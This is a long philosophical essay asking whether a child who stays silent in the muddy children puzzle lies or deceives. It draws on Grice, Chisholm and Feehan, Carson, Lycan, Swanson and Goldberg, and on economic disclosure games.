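The puzzle guarantees that the rule is common knowledge and that everyone expects the others to obey it, but the argument does not require so strong an expectation. "I don't know" keeps its meaning even though English speakers know that people sometimes say it when they do know. Anne can fool the others only if they trust her, but she can lie even if they don't believe her.

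Anne's belief that she knows causes little trouble either, since a child who can tell what she believes can tell whether she is unsure. An odd case arises when only Anne and Bill are playing and Anne alone is muddy. Her silence in round 1 convinces Bill that he is muddy too. If he then tries to trick her in turn by staying put in round 2, he believes that "I don't know" is false, because he thinks he knows he is muddy. But he is clean, and a false belief is not knowledge, so "I don't know" is true.

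The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar spoken case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding with his cousins tells his interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery, which turns out to be true. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, and so did Bill if his silence was a statement. Some philosophers also require a lie to be false, and on their definition neither of them lied.

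### What does she intend, and whom does she address?

If Anne wants Bill to step forward by mistake, she has to make him believe that she doesn't know whether she is muddy, because he infers from this that he is muddy himself. She therefore intends him to have both false beliefs.

If Anne stays put only because she is ashamed to walk out muddy in front of everyone, she doesn't lie on the traditional definition. She may foresee that Bill will draw the wrong conclusion, but that isn't why she stays put, and she would be just as content if he concluded nothing. By Chisholm and Feehan's definition, she hasn't made a statement, because she doesn't intend anyone to take her to be using an expression. The same is true of the child whose boot is stuck, although the logics of lying classify that child as a liar.

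Some philosophers think lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson's example is a student who has cheated and denies it to the dean. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson says the student is lying, because he states a falsehood in a setting where making a statement amounts to guaranteeing its truth. A definition like this might also count Anne as lying if she stays silent out of shame and doesn't care what Bill believes. But Carson still requires a statement, so her silence would have to count as one.

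Anne also can't hope to fool the father, who made the request, because he can see that she is breaking the rule. If her response is addressed to him alone, Bill and Cath are only listening in, and the traditional definition doesn't allow for lies to people who are listening in. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Mickey and Danny, who believe that the F.B.I. is monitoring their calls. Mickey tells Danny that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow, to mislead the agents. By the traditional definition he has not lied to the agents, because he wasn't speaking to them.

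Anne does address the other children. People can lie to a general audience, as an advertiser does, and the children respond in front of one another. The father can already work out who knows what, so only the children have anything to learn from a round, which makes it hard to see him as the sole audience. A weaker reply is to widen the definition of lying to include anyone the speaker believes is listening, as some philosophers do.

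### Is her silence only evidence?

The remaining premise is that a child who stays put makes a statement. The father asked the children who know to step forward. He didn't say that staying put would count as a statement, and the children didn't agree on any code. Perhaps Bill learns from Anne's staying put only as he might learn from a footprint that somebody has crossed the lawn. A footprint is a natural sign, and people who fake footprints mislead others without stating anything.

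Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gives the classic account of this difference. He calls it natural meaning when spots mean measles, and nonnatural meaning when three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles, but the three rings meant that the bus was full even if the conductor had miscounted.

Anne's case is hard to classify by this test. Once Bill discovers the trick, he might say, "Her staying put meant that she didn't know, but she did." He could at least as naturally say that he *thought* it meant that. If she had said "No" aloud, he would not hesitate to say what her answer meant.

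Even if everyone knows the rule behind the silent child's behaviour, that isn't enough to make her silence a way of telling them something. Grice points out that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, so anyone who sees them do it can conclude that they are going. Yet putting on a tail coat doesn't mean, in the nonnatural sense, that one is going to a dance. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts the word "WOMEN" on a restroom door, a conventional sign, with the sight of women going in and out, a natural one. The women follow a rule everyone knows, and an onlooker can learn from them which room it is, but they aren't telling the onlooker anything.

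Grice proposes that to mean something by an act, a person must intend to produce a belief in someone, and must intend this to happen partly through that person's recognising the intention. He compares two ways of telling Mr. X that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would convince Mr. X whatever he thought Grice intended, even if Grice had left it in the room by accident. If Grice draws him a picture instead, Mr. X has to recognise that it is meant to inform him and isn't just a doodle. Grice counts only the drawing as nonnatural meaning.

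Anne's silence looks more like Grice's photograph. To conclude that he is muddy, Bill has to think that Anne follows the rule, but not that she wants to inform him of anything. He would reason the same way if he thought she had never considered what the others might learn from her. Even if an honest child hopes the others will notice that she is standing still, she resembles the child in another of Grice's examples, who feels faint and lets her mother see how pale she is. Grice thinks that such a child openly lets her mother know something without telling her.

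This is because Anne's trick depends on Bill not seeing that she has decided anything, not because staying put is an omission. Grice is inclined to say that if he pointedly fails to greet an acquaintance in the street, he does mean something by it, because the acquaintance has no reason to be hurt unless he sees that it was deliberate.

Some philosophers hold that a liar also betrays a particular kind of trust. According to Charles Fried, anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, and a liar makes and breaks this promise at the same moment. Bill trusts Anne too, but he trusts her to do as her father asks, and she has not obviously promised him anything.

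Suppose that only Anne and Bill are playing and both are muddy. After the silent first round, it is common knowledge between them that both know they are muddy. In round 2, Bill steps forward and Anne stays put. If she had said "No", Bill would have known it was false, but the word would still have meant that she didn't know. When she just stands there, he is unlikely to think she is claiming not to know. He will think she is being stubborn. This favours the view that her stillness was only ever evidence, since evidence loses its force when something else explains it better.

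### Silence as an agreed signal

The main reply to this objection also comes from Fried, who allows that people can lie by remaining silent if they have agreed beforehand that silence will stand for a statement. Chisholm and Feehan's definition mentions a language, but a language for this purpose could have just two signs, one of which is doing nothing. Lamport's null message, by which one computer process signals to another that it has nothing to report, is such a sign.

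Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lying by Omission*, give the example of a warrant canary. A government can secretly order an internet company to hand over information about its users and forbid it to tell anyone. So the company publishes a statement every day that it hasn't received such an order. On a day when one arrives, it publishes nothing, and anyone paying attention understands why. If the company skipped the statement on a day without an order to frighten its users, it would be using an established signal to convey a falsehood. But the company hopes to inform people without breaking the ban on telling them, so it needs the law not to treat its silence as a statement.

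According to Chernak and colleagues and the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who uses agreed silence to convey a falsehood has sent a signal. She has therefore lied by commission rather than omission, even though she neither moved nor spoke. On this view, van Ditmarsch can be right that Anne lies even if the philosophers are right that nobody lies by omission. They would disagree only about how to describe what she did.

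People seldom agree explicitly on what signs mean, so it matters less than it may seem that the father imposed the rule without asking the children. Drivers were not consulted about red lights either. Grice still accepts that a change to red means that traffic must stop, though he finds it unnatural to say that some particular person means this by it.

A stronger reason to treat standing still as a signal is that a child has no reason to step forward except to show that she knows. In van Ditmarsch's version, the father says, "Will those who know whether they are muddy step forward." People use the same wording to ask for a show of hands, and keeping one's hand down then counts as answering no. A Californian court took this view of a prospective juror who failed to raise his hand.

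On the other side, a sign for one thing doesn't automatically create a sign for its opposite. Three rings mean that the bus is full, but no rings doesn't mean that there are seats, unless the conductor has to ring whenever the bus is full. The father's rule does impose such an obligation, but this may only make silence more reliable evidence. Police officers have to wear a uniform, but many philosophers would deny that an impostor who puts one on has made a statement.

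The request to step forward can be understood in two ways, and whether Anne lies by staying put depends largely on which one the children adopt. If they treat each round as a question with two possible answers, staying put is an answer, and Anne has lied if she does it to trick the others. If they treat the request as an instruction, she has disobeyed it and let the others draw a false conclusion. The puzzle's assumptions don't settle which understanding is right, because the children can make the same inferences on either one.

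In *Question 111. Dissimulation and hypocrisy*, available in English on the website New Advent, Aquinas says that people can lie by deeds as well as by words, and he calls lying by deeds dissimulation. The deed need not belong to any code, because he regards outward deeds as natural signs of a person's intention. But he exempts people who merely fail to show what they are, so someone may hide a sin without dissembling. A man who enters a religious order sincerely and then fails through weakness may go on wearing the habit, because he isn't obliged to disclose his sin by taking it off. Anne is obliged to disclose what she knows, and Aquinas doesn't discuss whether the exemption would cover her.

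### From a spoken "No" to a missed gunshot

The argument is strongest when the children answer aloud. CSU Bakersfield's *The "muddy children" puzzle* spells out their "No" as "I don't know whether I have or don't have mud". If Anne knows whether she has mud but says this to the group, wanting the others to believe it, she meets all four conditions of the traditional definition without any appeal to a code.

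She isn't silent, however. If she said nothing while Bill and Cath said "No", she would have failed to answer, and Bill could not conclude that she didn't know. In this version, silence just withholds information. It looks like an answer only under a rule like the father's, where the one possible response is to step forward.

The argument is weakest when the act has a purpose other than communication. Van Ditmarsch reprints a Christmas puzzle by the mathematician Gerhard Woeginger, in which Santa Claus puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes and rings a bell every five minutes. A gnome who has worked out his hat's colour must leave at the next ring, and he gets coffee and cake in the next room. The remaining gnomes reason from who has left. A gnome who knows his colour but stays may lead the others to wrong conclusions, but he may have stayed only because he doesn't want cake. It would be strange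 to say he has told them he doesn't know his colour.

The wives under Henrietta I are in the same position, with more at stake, since a wife who lets midnight pass has declined to carry out a punishment. Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. Only the wave means anything in his sense, and shooting a husband is like standing in the road. Even a wife who spares her husband so that her neighbours will shoot theirs is relying on them to misread the evidence, like the man in another of Grice's examples who leaves somebody else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder for the detective to find.

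Queen Margaret's orders are an exception, because the shots the wives fire into the air serve only to inform the others. A wife who should have fired and did not has misused something very like a code. So the answer depends on whether the act someone fails to perform has any purpose besides informing the others, not on whether the story involves guns or muddy foreheads. By that standard, stepping forward at the father's request is closer to Margaret's shots into the air than to Henrietta's executions.

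The argument doesn't apply to the oldest versions of the puzzle, because no rule tells Kraitchik's laughing philosophers to stop once they know about their own faces. A philosopher who knew and kept laughing would be faking amusement. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists fake smiles, along with wearing a wig and faking a limp, among the things people do without making a statement, and so without lying.

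### Definitions that don't require a statement

Some psychologists would say that Anne lies whether or not she has made a statement. Paul Ekman's *Deception* defines a lie as an act in which someone deliberately misleads another person without giving notice of that intention. He recognises two main types, falsifying and concealing. If your partner asks how work was and you shrug, without mentioning that you lost your job that day, you have lied by concealing. The psychologist Aldert Vrij similarly counts as a lie any deliberate attempt, without forewarning, to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. David Livingstone Smith goes further and includes any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information.

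All three definitions cover Anne if she sets out to trick Bill, but they differ if she stays put because she is ashamed. Vrij's definition then excludes her, because she isn't trying to give anyone a false belief. Smith's may include her if she stays put to keep others from learning what she knows. Ekman's and Vrij's definitions also require that the liar give no forewarning. If Anne announced before the game that she might not play along, she would not be lying by either definition when she stayed put, and she would not fool a careful listener.

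These definitions have the drawback of making lying much the same as intentional deception, so the man with the handkerchief becomes a liar, and so does someone who fakes a limp. This may do no harm for a psychologist who studies how people mislead one another. But it answers the question about Anne by removing the distinction between lying and deceiving, which is what the question was about. According to Ekman's own page, not everyone regards concealment as lying.

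Klieber (2021), in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, argues that someone who remains silent in an exchange can be actively contributing to it, without treating the silence as a statement. She builds on Grice's later idea of conversational implicature, which is what a speaker gets across without saying it. If Anne's silence works this way, she is still not lying under the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with Valentino the night before. Mary misleads her boyfriend without lying to him. Some philosophers do count a false implicature as a lie, but their cases start from a truthful statement like Mary's, and Anne has made no statement.

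*To Say the Least* explains deceptive withholding as a breach of Grice's first maxim of Quantity, which requires people to contribute as much information as the exchange needs. It reclassifies some supposed cases of withholding as lies, including cases that involve scalar expressions, such as when a speaker says "some" but knows that "all" is true. Anne clearly breaks the maxim, since the father has specified what each child must contribute, but she has used no word that could carry a false meaning.

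Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, is closer to van Ditmarsch. He thinks that not speaking may be lying in contexts where it can be construed as communication. This condition is weaker than Fried's requirement of an agreed signal, because people can construe a silence as communication without arranging anything in advance. Bill could easily interpret Anne's staying put this way. But if his interpretation were enough, the child with the stuck boot would be lying too. The definitions of lying that Fallis has proposed elsewhere avoid this result because they require the liar to intend to communicate something false.

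The philosopher Andreas Stokke also leaves the intention to deceive out of his definition of lying. He holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false and thereby propose that it become common ground. The common ground is what everyone in a conversation accepts for the purposes of that conversation, and accepts that the others accept. This definition seems to fit the muddy children well, because after round 1, Bill and Cath both take it as common ground that Anne doesn't know, just as they would if she had said so.

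However, things can enter the common ground without anyone proposing them. If a dog walked in among the children, they would all take it for granted that there was a dog in the room. So everyone's accepting that Anne doesn't know can't show that she proposed it. Stokke also ties what a person says closely to the meanings of the words used, and Anne has used no words. In the case with two muddy children, Anne and Bill both know the answer in round 2. If Anne said "No" to Bill then, she could be lying on Stokke's view with no hope of fooling him, because he could recognise her proposal and reject it. If she only stands still, it is hard to say what he would be rejecting.

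## Is the silent child deceiving, even if she does not lie?

Deceiving someone doesn't require a statement. In an example of Immanuel Kant's, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. They say nothing, but the thief concludes that they are going away. So Anne may deceive Bill and Cath by staying put, even if her stillness is only evidence. It also doesn't matter whether she is addressing them or her father. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can deceive eavesdroppers, even though they can't lie to them on the traditional definition of lying.

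Unlike lying, though, deceiving has to succeed. If Bill suspects a trick and draws no conclusion, Anne has only tried to deceive him.

### Causing a false belief

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, since a white object that looks red in a certain light would then deceive whoever sees it. It also covers innocent misunderstandings. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi has misled Paul without deceiving him.

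Suppose again that only Anne is muddy, and that she stays put in round 1 to fool the others. Before the round, Bill has no belief about whether he is muddy. Afterwards he believes that he is, and Anne can see that he isn't. He also falsely believes that she didn't know whether she was muddy. If her silence caused these beliefs, she has deceived him about both.

In one of several amendments to the traditional definition, Thomas Carson adds that a person can deceive someone by causing him to *persist* in a false belief. This matters when Anne and Bill play alone, because Anne can produce Bill's error by standing still in round 1 and then preserve it by stepping forward with him in round 2. Stepping forward does show that she knows her own state, but it can still deceive him, just as Mary deceived her boyfriend by telling him the truth about Valentino's illness.

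Carson also suggests that a deceiver needn't believe the other person's belief is false, as long as she doesn't believe it is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it isn't, he has deceived her. This extension makes no difference to Anne's case, because she can see the forehead of every child she misleads.

A further amendment requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the other person bases the false belief. On this view, Andrew hasn't deceived Ben if he makes him believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, or by getting him to read somebody else's book that claims to prove there are vampires. But if Andrew writes the book himself to convince Ben, and succeeds, he has deceived him. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, likewise argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deceptive,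 which makes deception narrower than philosophers have traditionally taken it to be.

Anne seems to meet the evidence condition. She didn't invent the rule that makes staying put a sign of ignorance, just as Andrew didn't invent English. But she chose whether Bill saw her step forward or stay put, and he based his conclusion on what he saw.

### Deception by commission and by omission

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose definition of a statement came up earlier, also distinguished eight types of deception. The types differ in what happens to the other person's beliefs, for which there are four possibilities, and in whether the deceiver causes this (deception by commission) or merely allows it (deception by omission). The table illustrates the eight types with Anne and Bill on an ordinary day, outside the puzzle.

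| What happens to Bill | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| He gains a false belief | Anne tells him that he is muddy when he is clean | Anne hears Cath tell him this and doesn't object |
| He keeps a false belief | Anne sends away someone who was about to correct him | Anne doesn't correct him |
| He loses a true belief | Anne distracts him until he forgets it | Anne lets someone else distract him |
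| He goes without a true belief | Anne hides the mirror that he was about to look in | Anne doesn't mention that there is a mirror nearby |

Chisholm and Feehan call the types in the first two rows positive deception and those in the last two negative deception. Many people would not call the negative types deception at all. If someone hides part of the newspaper so that a friend won't read about a distant earthquake, the friend stays ignorant of the earthquake but is not mistaken about anything. James Mahon has made this objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out and points to a similar passage in Carson. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas don't call hiding the truth deception.

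The objection matters when Anne and Bill are both muddy and only Anne stays put in round 2. If both had stepped forward, Cath would have learned that she was clean. Instead, she is left with a contradiction. If she responds by suspending judgement about whether she is muddy, Anne has prevented her from gaining a true belief but has not given her a false one about the mud. Chisholm and Feehan would call this negative deception, but on the traditional definition Anne has not deceived Cath about whether she is muddy.

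When only Anne is muddy, the objection doesn't help her. Her silence prevents Bill from learning that he is clean, but it also leaves him with the false belief that he is muddy, so it is positive deception if it is deception at all.

It is less clear whether Anne deceives Bill by commission or by omission. If a failure to act can be a cause, she deceives him by commission, even though she does it by not stepping forward. Chisholm and Feehan distinguish the two by whether the deceiver causes the mistake or allows it, and a person can allow something only if it is already under way or would otherwise happen. When Cath tells Bill that he is muddy, his mistake is already under way, and Anne can stop it or let it continue. In round 1 of the puzzle, no mistake is under way. Bill is waiting to see what Anne does, and whether he reaches the right conclusion depends on it.

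### Can a failure to act cause a belief?

People have long doubted whether failures to act can cause anything. When Anne doesn't step forward, it may seem that nothing has happened that could have an effect.

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, discusses John, who sees a child struggling in the sea, decides not to bother, and watches the child drown. According to the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, the fact that John did not act causes such a result, not whatever he did instead. Clarke replies that even if Sartorio is right, the child still goes unsaved, in a sense, as a result of John's remaining on the beach, because he can't rescue the child while standing there. This connection need not be causal. Anyone uneasy about causation by omission could likewise say that Bill's error results from Anne's standing where she was, since she couldn't do that and also step forward.

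Bill's case is also easier than the drowning child's, because he is watching. He sees Anne still in her place after the request, and nobody doubts that seeing something can cause a belief. One might object that he isn't reasoning from the sight of her standing there, since he would have drawn the same conclusion if she had been hopping or waving. All that matters to him is that she didn't step forward. Clarke makes a related point against John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a simple omission consists in whatever one's body is doing at the time. Someone who waves an arm at her side, first fast and then slowly, has omitted to raise it, but her omission wasn't first fast and then slow. This is a good reason not to identify Anne's omission with her hopping. But even if the two are distinct, Bill finds out that she didn't step forward by seeing her hop.

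The greater difficulty is that too many omissions seem to count as causes of Bill's mistake. He would have avoided it if Anne had stepped forward, but also if his father had announced that Anne knew whether she was muddy, or if a neighbour who could see all three faces had told him he was clean. If deliberately staying silent were enough to deceive someone whenever speaking would have prevented his mistake, then everyone who could have warned Bill and chose not to would be a deceiver.

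The evidence condition distinguishes Anne's silence from the neighbour's. Bill's argument that he is muddy starts from Anne's staying put and fails without it. He doesn't use the neighbour's silence in his reasoning, and he may not even know that the neighbour is there.

When two children are muddy and both stay put, either could have prevented Cath's mistake by stepping forward, so neither can say that the other's silence would have misled her anyway. Suppose Anne stays put as a trick and Bill does so out of embarrassment. Anne gets the result she wanted, but only because Bill also stayed put, which she couldn't count on. Whether she *intentionally* caused Cath's belief depends on how much luck an intentional act can involve, and philosophers disagree about that in other contexts too.

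A different problem arises if Anne couldn't have moved. In one version of Clarke's story, John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Clarke agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that John is then not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for deciding not to and for not trying. Now suppose that Anne decides to fool the others by staying put, unaware that her boot is stuck in the mud. Bill makes the mistake she hoped for, but he would have made it whatever she decided. By the same reasoning, she is responsible for her decision but not for failing to step forward. It seems more accurate to say that she meant to deceive Bill, but that he was misled because her boot was stuck.

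But being unable to do otherwise doesn't always excuse someone. In another version, there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help if he had seriously considered it. John never considers it, so the monitor never intervenes. Clarke judges that John can be responsible here, although he could not have saved the child. The difference seems to be that a decision to help would have led to a rescue. In the cases of the sharks and the stuck boot, a better decision would have changed nothing.

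### The trickster, the ashamed child and the slow child

Now suppose Anne alone is muddy and is free to move, but she stays put in round 1 for one of three reasons. Bill makes the same mistake whichever reason she has.

If she wants to fool the others, she meets every condition in the definitions so far. She knows that Bill is clean, wants him to believe otherwise, and gives him the evidence that convinces him.

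If Anne stays put out of shame, she may foresee Bill's mistake, but she isn't acting in order to mislead him, so she doesn't deceive him on the traditional definition. She does deceive him if intentionally *allowing* a false belief is enough, as it is when the definition includes Chisholm and Feehan's deception by omission. Anne knows that stepping forward would prevent Bill's mistake, and she decides not to do it. She could still tell him the truth after the round, so as long as she stays silent, she plainly allows him to remain in error.

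A child who stays still out of shame can also deceive in a more limited way. One ashamed child would be happy for everyone to know that she is refusing to move. Another hopes the others will think she hasn't worked out the answer, because open defiance would draw even more attention to her. On the traditional definition, the second child deceives the others about what she knows, because she wants them to believe falsely that she doesn't know her own state. This is so even though Bill's conclusion about his own forehead is only a side effect that she regrets. If she is playing with Bill alone and steps forward in round 2 so that he won't notice she is late, she also deliberately maintains his error, since she seems on time to him only as long as he thinks he is muddy too.

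The third child hasn't yet worked out that she is muddy. Her silence is truthful, and Bill is mistaken only because he assumes anyone in her position would have known. On nearly every definition, she hasn't deceived him. But Chisholm and Feehan think people can deceive without intending to, and their broadest definition requires only causing or allowing someone to acquire a false belief. On that definition, the slow child deceives Bill, as Steffi deceived Paul. The word can be used this way, but we then need another word to distinguish the trickster from the slow child.

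### The father's silence

Unlike Bill and Cath, the father can tell at once that Anne has broken his rule, and he can foresee their mistake. He could prevent it by telling them, but he says nothing about it and repeats his request.

Bill's error depends on both Anne's silence and his father's, since either of them could have prevented it. But Bill can learn only from Anne's silence, because he can assume that she would have stepped forward if she had known. No rule requires the father to speak up when a child disobeys, and in the story he only watches between requests. For all Bill knows, his father would have kept quiet whether or not a child had disobeyed, so his silence is no evidence that the children obeyed.

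The father's silence would have a meaning if the story made it common knowledge that he always scolds a child who breaks his rule. Bill could then reason that if he were clean, Anne would have disobeyed and their father would be scolding her. Since he hears no scolding, he would have a second argument that he is muddy. This argument would mislead him even if he had doubts about Anne, as long as he trusted his father. If the father stayed silent to see Bill embarrass himself, he would be deceiving Bill in the same way that Anne does.

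In the original story, the father only withholds what he knows. The next table compares him with the three versions of Anne, on the assumption that the ashamed child is the one who merely foresees Bill's mistake, and that the father deliberately lets the mistake happen but doesn't try to cause it.

| Who stays silent | If a deceiver must set out to cause the false belief by way of evidence | If intentionally allowing it is enough | If intention isn't needed |
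|---|---|---|---|
| Anne, to fool the others | deceives | deceives | deceives |
| Anne, out of shame | doesn't deceive | deceives | deceives |
| Anne, before she has worked it out | doesn't deceive | doesn't deceive | deceives |
| The father | doesn't deceive | deceives | deceives |

The middle column puts the father, the ashamed child and the trickster in the same class. Chisholm and Feehan accept results like this. One of their types of deception covers an adult who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. Carson's definition is stricter, because it requires the deceiver to intentionally cause someone to believe a falsehood or to go on believing it. The father has information that Bill lacks and would like to have, but he meets Carson's condition only if he is keeping Bill in error, which takes more than declining to correct him.

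Lycan defends a distinction of this kind in *The morality of deception*, arguing that lying and positively misleading someone differ in a large and principled way from merely not revealing something one knows. People often talk instead as though there were a sliding scale from outright lying through misleading, concealing and withholding to a mere lack of openness, with each step slightly less deceptive and less wrong than the one before.

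Lycan grants that people can deceive by remaining silent in some contexts, and he doesn't draw this line between speech and silence. The puzzle is a good candidate for such a context. Anne and her father both know the truth and stay silent, but Bill can infer something only from Anne's silence. If the line is between giving someone a reason to believe a falsehood and leaving him without the truth, Anne does the first and her father does the second. Lycan also allows that silence can be wrong without being deceptive. If Bill were about to do something worse than take an embarrassing step, his father might have a duty to speak. The husbands in Moses and colleagues' story would certainly have wanted their queen to call out on the second night. Her failure to do so would have been a terrible wrong, but that wouldn't have made it deception.

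Philosophers also disagree about whether deceiving Bill without lying would be any better than lying to him. Lycan finds no good argument that a flat lie is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving someone by what one implies. Chisholm and Feehan, in a passage reproduced in the course handout *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, argue that someone who asserts something gives the listener a right to expect that she believes it, so that lying is "essentially a breach of faith". They don't think other kinds of deception involve such a right. That seems true of the thief, who has no right to expect the owner of a packed bag to leave town. It is less obviously true of Bill, because he and Anne are playing by a rule that each expects the other to keep, and she can fool him only because he expects her to keep it. If the rule gives the children, and not only their father, a right to expect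 this of each other, then Anne's trick is open to much of the same objection that Chisholm and Feehan make to lying.

### When people expect someone to speak

Outside the puzzle, rules seldom fix what a silence means. But people often expect one another to say something, and this expectation can be enough for them to learn from a silence.

Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that when people expect someone to apologise, object or otherwise speak up, and she doesn't, she often conveys that she lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to do so. Swanson calls this an omissive implicature. The term stretches Grice's idea of implicature, in which a speaker implicates one thing by saying another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature therefore doesn't count expressing something by silence as implicature in Grice's sense, though it grants that the two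 are alike in many important ways.

Suppose that Bill has mud on his chin and is about to have his photograph taken. Anne sees it and says nothing, because she thinks the picture will be funnier this way. If Bill has never wondered about his face, he goes on assuming that it is clean, and she lets him. But he may have been watching her and taken her silence as evidence that his face is clean, since friends usually mention such things. In that case, she has deceived him, even though no rule required her to speak.

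Such a silence is weaker evidence than staying put under the father's rule. Anne may not have noticed the mud, or she may have thought it rude to point it out. The implicature Swanson describes leaves these possibilities open, because it doesn't include why she lacked sufficient reason to speak. It may even be true when Bill's conclusion is false. Anne did lack sufficient reason to mention the mud, all things considered, because she wanted a funny picture. Bill goes wrong by adding his own explanation for her silence, and she deceives him by counting on him to add that explanation. Under the father's rule he has much less to add, because a child who keeps the rule stays put only when she doesn't know.

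People can also mislead one another this way without intending to. In an example of Swanson's, everyone at a restaurant table would like some hot sauce, but nobody wants to be the only one to send the waiter on a special trip. The waiter asks whether they need anything else. As the silence lengthens, it becomes common ground that nobody wants anything, although everyone does. Like the muddy children, each diner has private information and watches the others do nothing. But the diners have an unspoken reason for keeping quiet, so their silence doesn't reliably show what they want, and they converge on a falsehood. None of them has deceived the others on the traditional definition, since none wants the others to believe the falsehood.

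Swanson finds the same pattern in a more serious case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra. A man on a crowded subway car racially abuses an Arab woman, and nobody intervenes. Even if every other passenger would like to object, each may take the others' silence as a sign that objecting is dangerous, or that some of them agree with the abuser. The longer the silence lasts, the stronger this evidence seems, and the less likely anyone is to speak up.

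If someone has been frightened into silence, a listener who takes her silence for agreement reads too much into it. On Swanson's account, it implicates only that she lacked sufficient reason to speak, and the threat explains why. The ashamed child's silence might be understood in a similar way. If children were merely expected to own up, with no rule requiring it, her silence would convey only that she lacked sufficient reason to step forward, which she would believe. The father's rule makes the same silence misleading because it makes no exception for shame.

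Sanford Goldberg thinks silence has a more definite default meaning. According to *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024), he holds that in a cooperative conversation, we are entitled to assume that someone who hears an assertion and says nothing doesn't reject it. When Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", Charly can expect Burcu to speak up. If Burcu doesn't, Charly may take the claim as accepted. Goldberg doesn't regard the silence as a speech act. He compares it to another of Grice's examples, in which a child breaks a vase and one parent leaves it out for the other to see. But he thinks people who silently disagree can do harm by misleading others.

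If Goldberg is right, when someone stays silent to keep Charly in error, Charly takes the silence as support for a false belief that was already there. In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, the silent person may then be causing the belief to continue rather than just allowing it to, at least if Charly would otherwise have had doubts.

The entitlement lapses if there is a better explanation for the silence. Goldberg's examples include being part of a large crowd, social occasions when people are supposed to keep quiet, serious consequences for objecting, oppression, and topics too trivial to argue about. Klieber objects that even when none of these applies, silence sometimes communicates dissent. She would rather interpret each silence in its context than adopt a general presumption of acceptance.

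This dispute bears on the father's silence after Bill steps forward in round 2 and so shows everyone that he thinks he knows his own state. If stepping forward is enough like an assertion, Goldberg's principle would entitle Bill to assume that his father doesn't reject it. The father had no claim to reject in round 1. However, the children may well think that a father who sets a puzzle will keep the answer to himself until everyone has finished, just as a quizmaster doesn't react to the first answer. If so, Bill still can't learn anything from his father's silence.

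### When silence should mean bad news

Silence can also become informative because people have something to gain by speaking. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which a sender has information that she can prove but not falsify. She may show or withhold it, and a receiver then estimates what it is.

Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The buyer guesses the quality, and the seller wants the guess to be as high as possible. If sellers never disclosed the quality, the buyer would guess 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better to disclose it. Once they do, the silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a seller with a 3 should disclose too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a seller with a 2 should also disclose. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the buyer can infer that a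 silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

The buyer reasons much as Bill does. He assumes that if the quality had been good, the seller would have shown it. The seller's self-interest supports this assumption, so nobody has to set a rule. But the buyer must work through the steps and trust that sellers have too.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this prediction in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information, as the theory predicts, but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have known this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to what they said they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes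 the senders as choosing the best response to the receivers' lack of scepticism, and the receivers as partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and whether she discloses it.

It is hard to say whether such a sender deceives anyone. She looks like the trickster in the puzzle because she profits from an error that she expects. But Bill had an open mind until Anne's silence gave him a false belief, and the sender's silence affects the receiver differently. Suppose the true quality is 1, and the receiver would guess 3 before the sender has a chance to disclose it. If he lowers his guess to 2 when she stays silent, her silence has brought him closer to the truth, though his guess is still too high. If he ignores her silence, he stays at 3. She hasn't given him misleading evidence in either case. A receiver who understood the game would have learned the truth from her silence, whereas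 Bill goes wrong because he reasons correctly from a rule that he trusts Anne to follow.

By this standard, a sender who withholds bad news usually keeps the receiver in the dark, and Lycan's break would separate her from Anne. There may be exceptions. If she had led the buyer to expect her to report any defects, he would take her silence to mean that there were none, and she would be in Anne's position.

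What people conclude from silence also depends on what else they know. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's private information, as a seller's reputation might be. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers who got no disclosure raised their guesses towards the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than without the signal. The loss was greatest at intermediate correlations, where people took the signal seriously although it was too noisy to replace disclosure. Anne likewise depends on her reputation for obedience, but Bill's trust in her makes her silence more informative to him, whereas trust in a good signal makes receivers less suspicious of silence.

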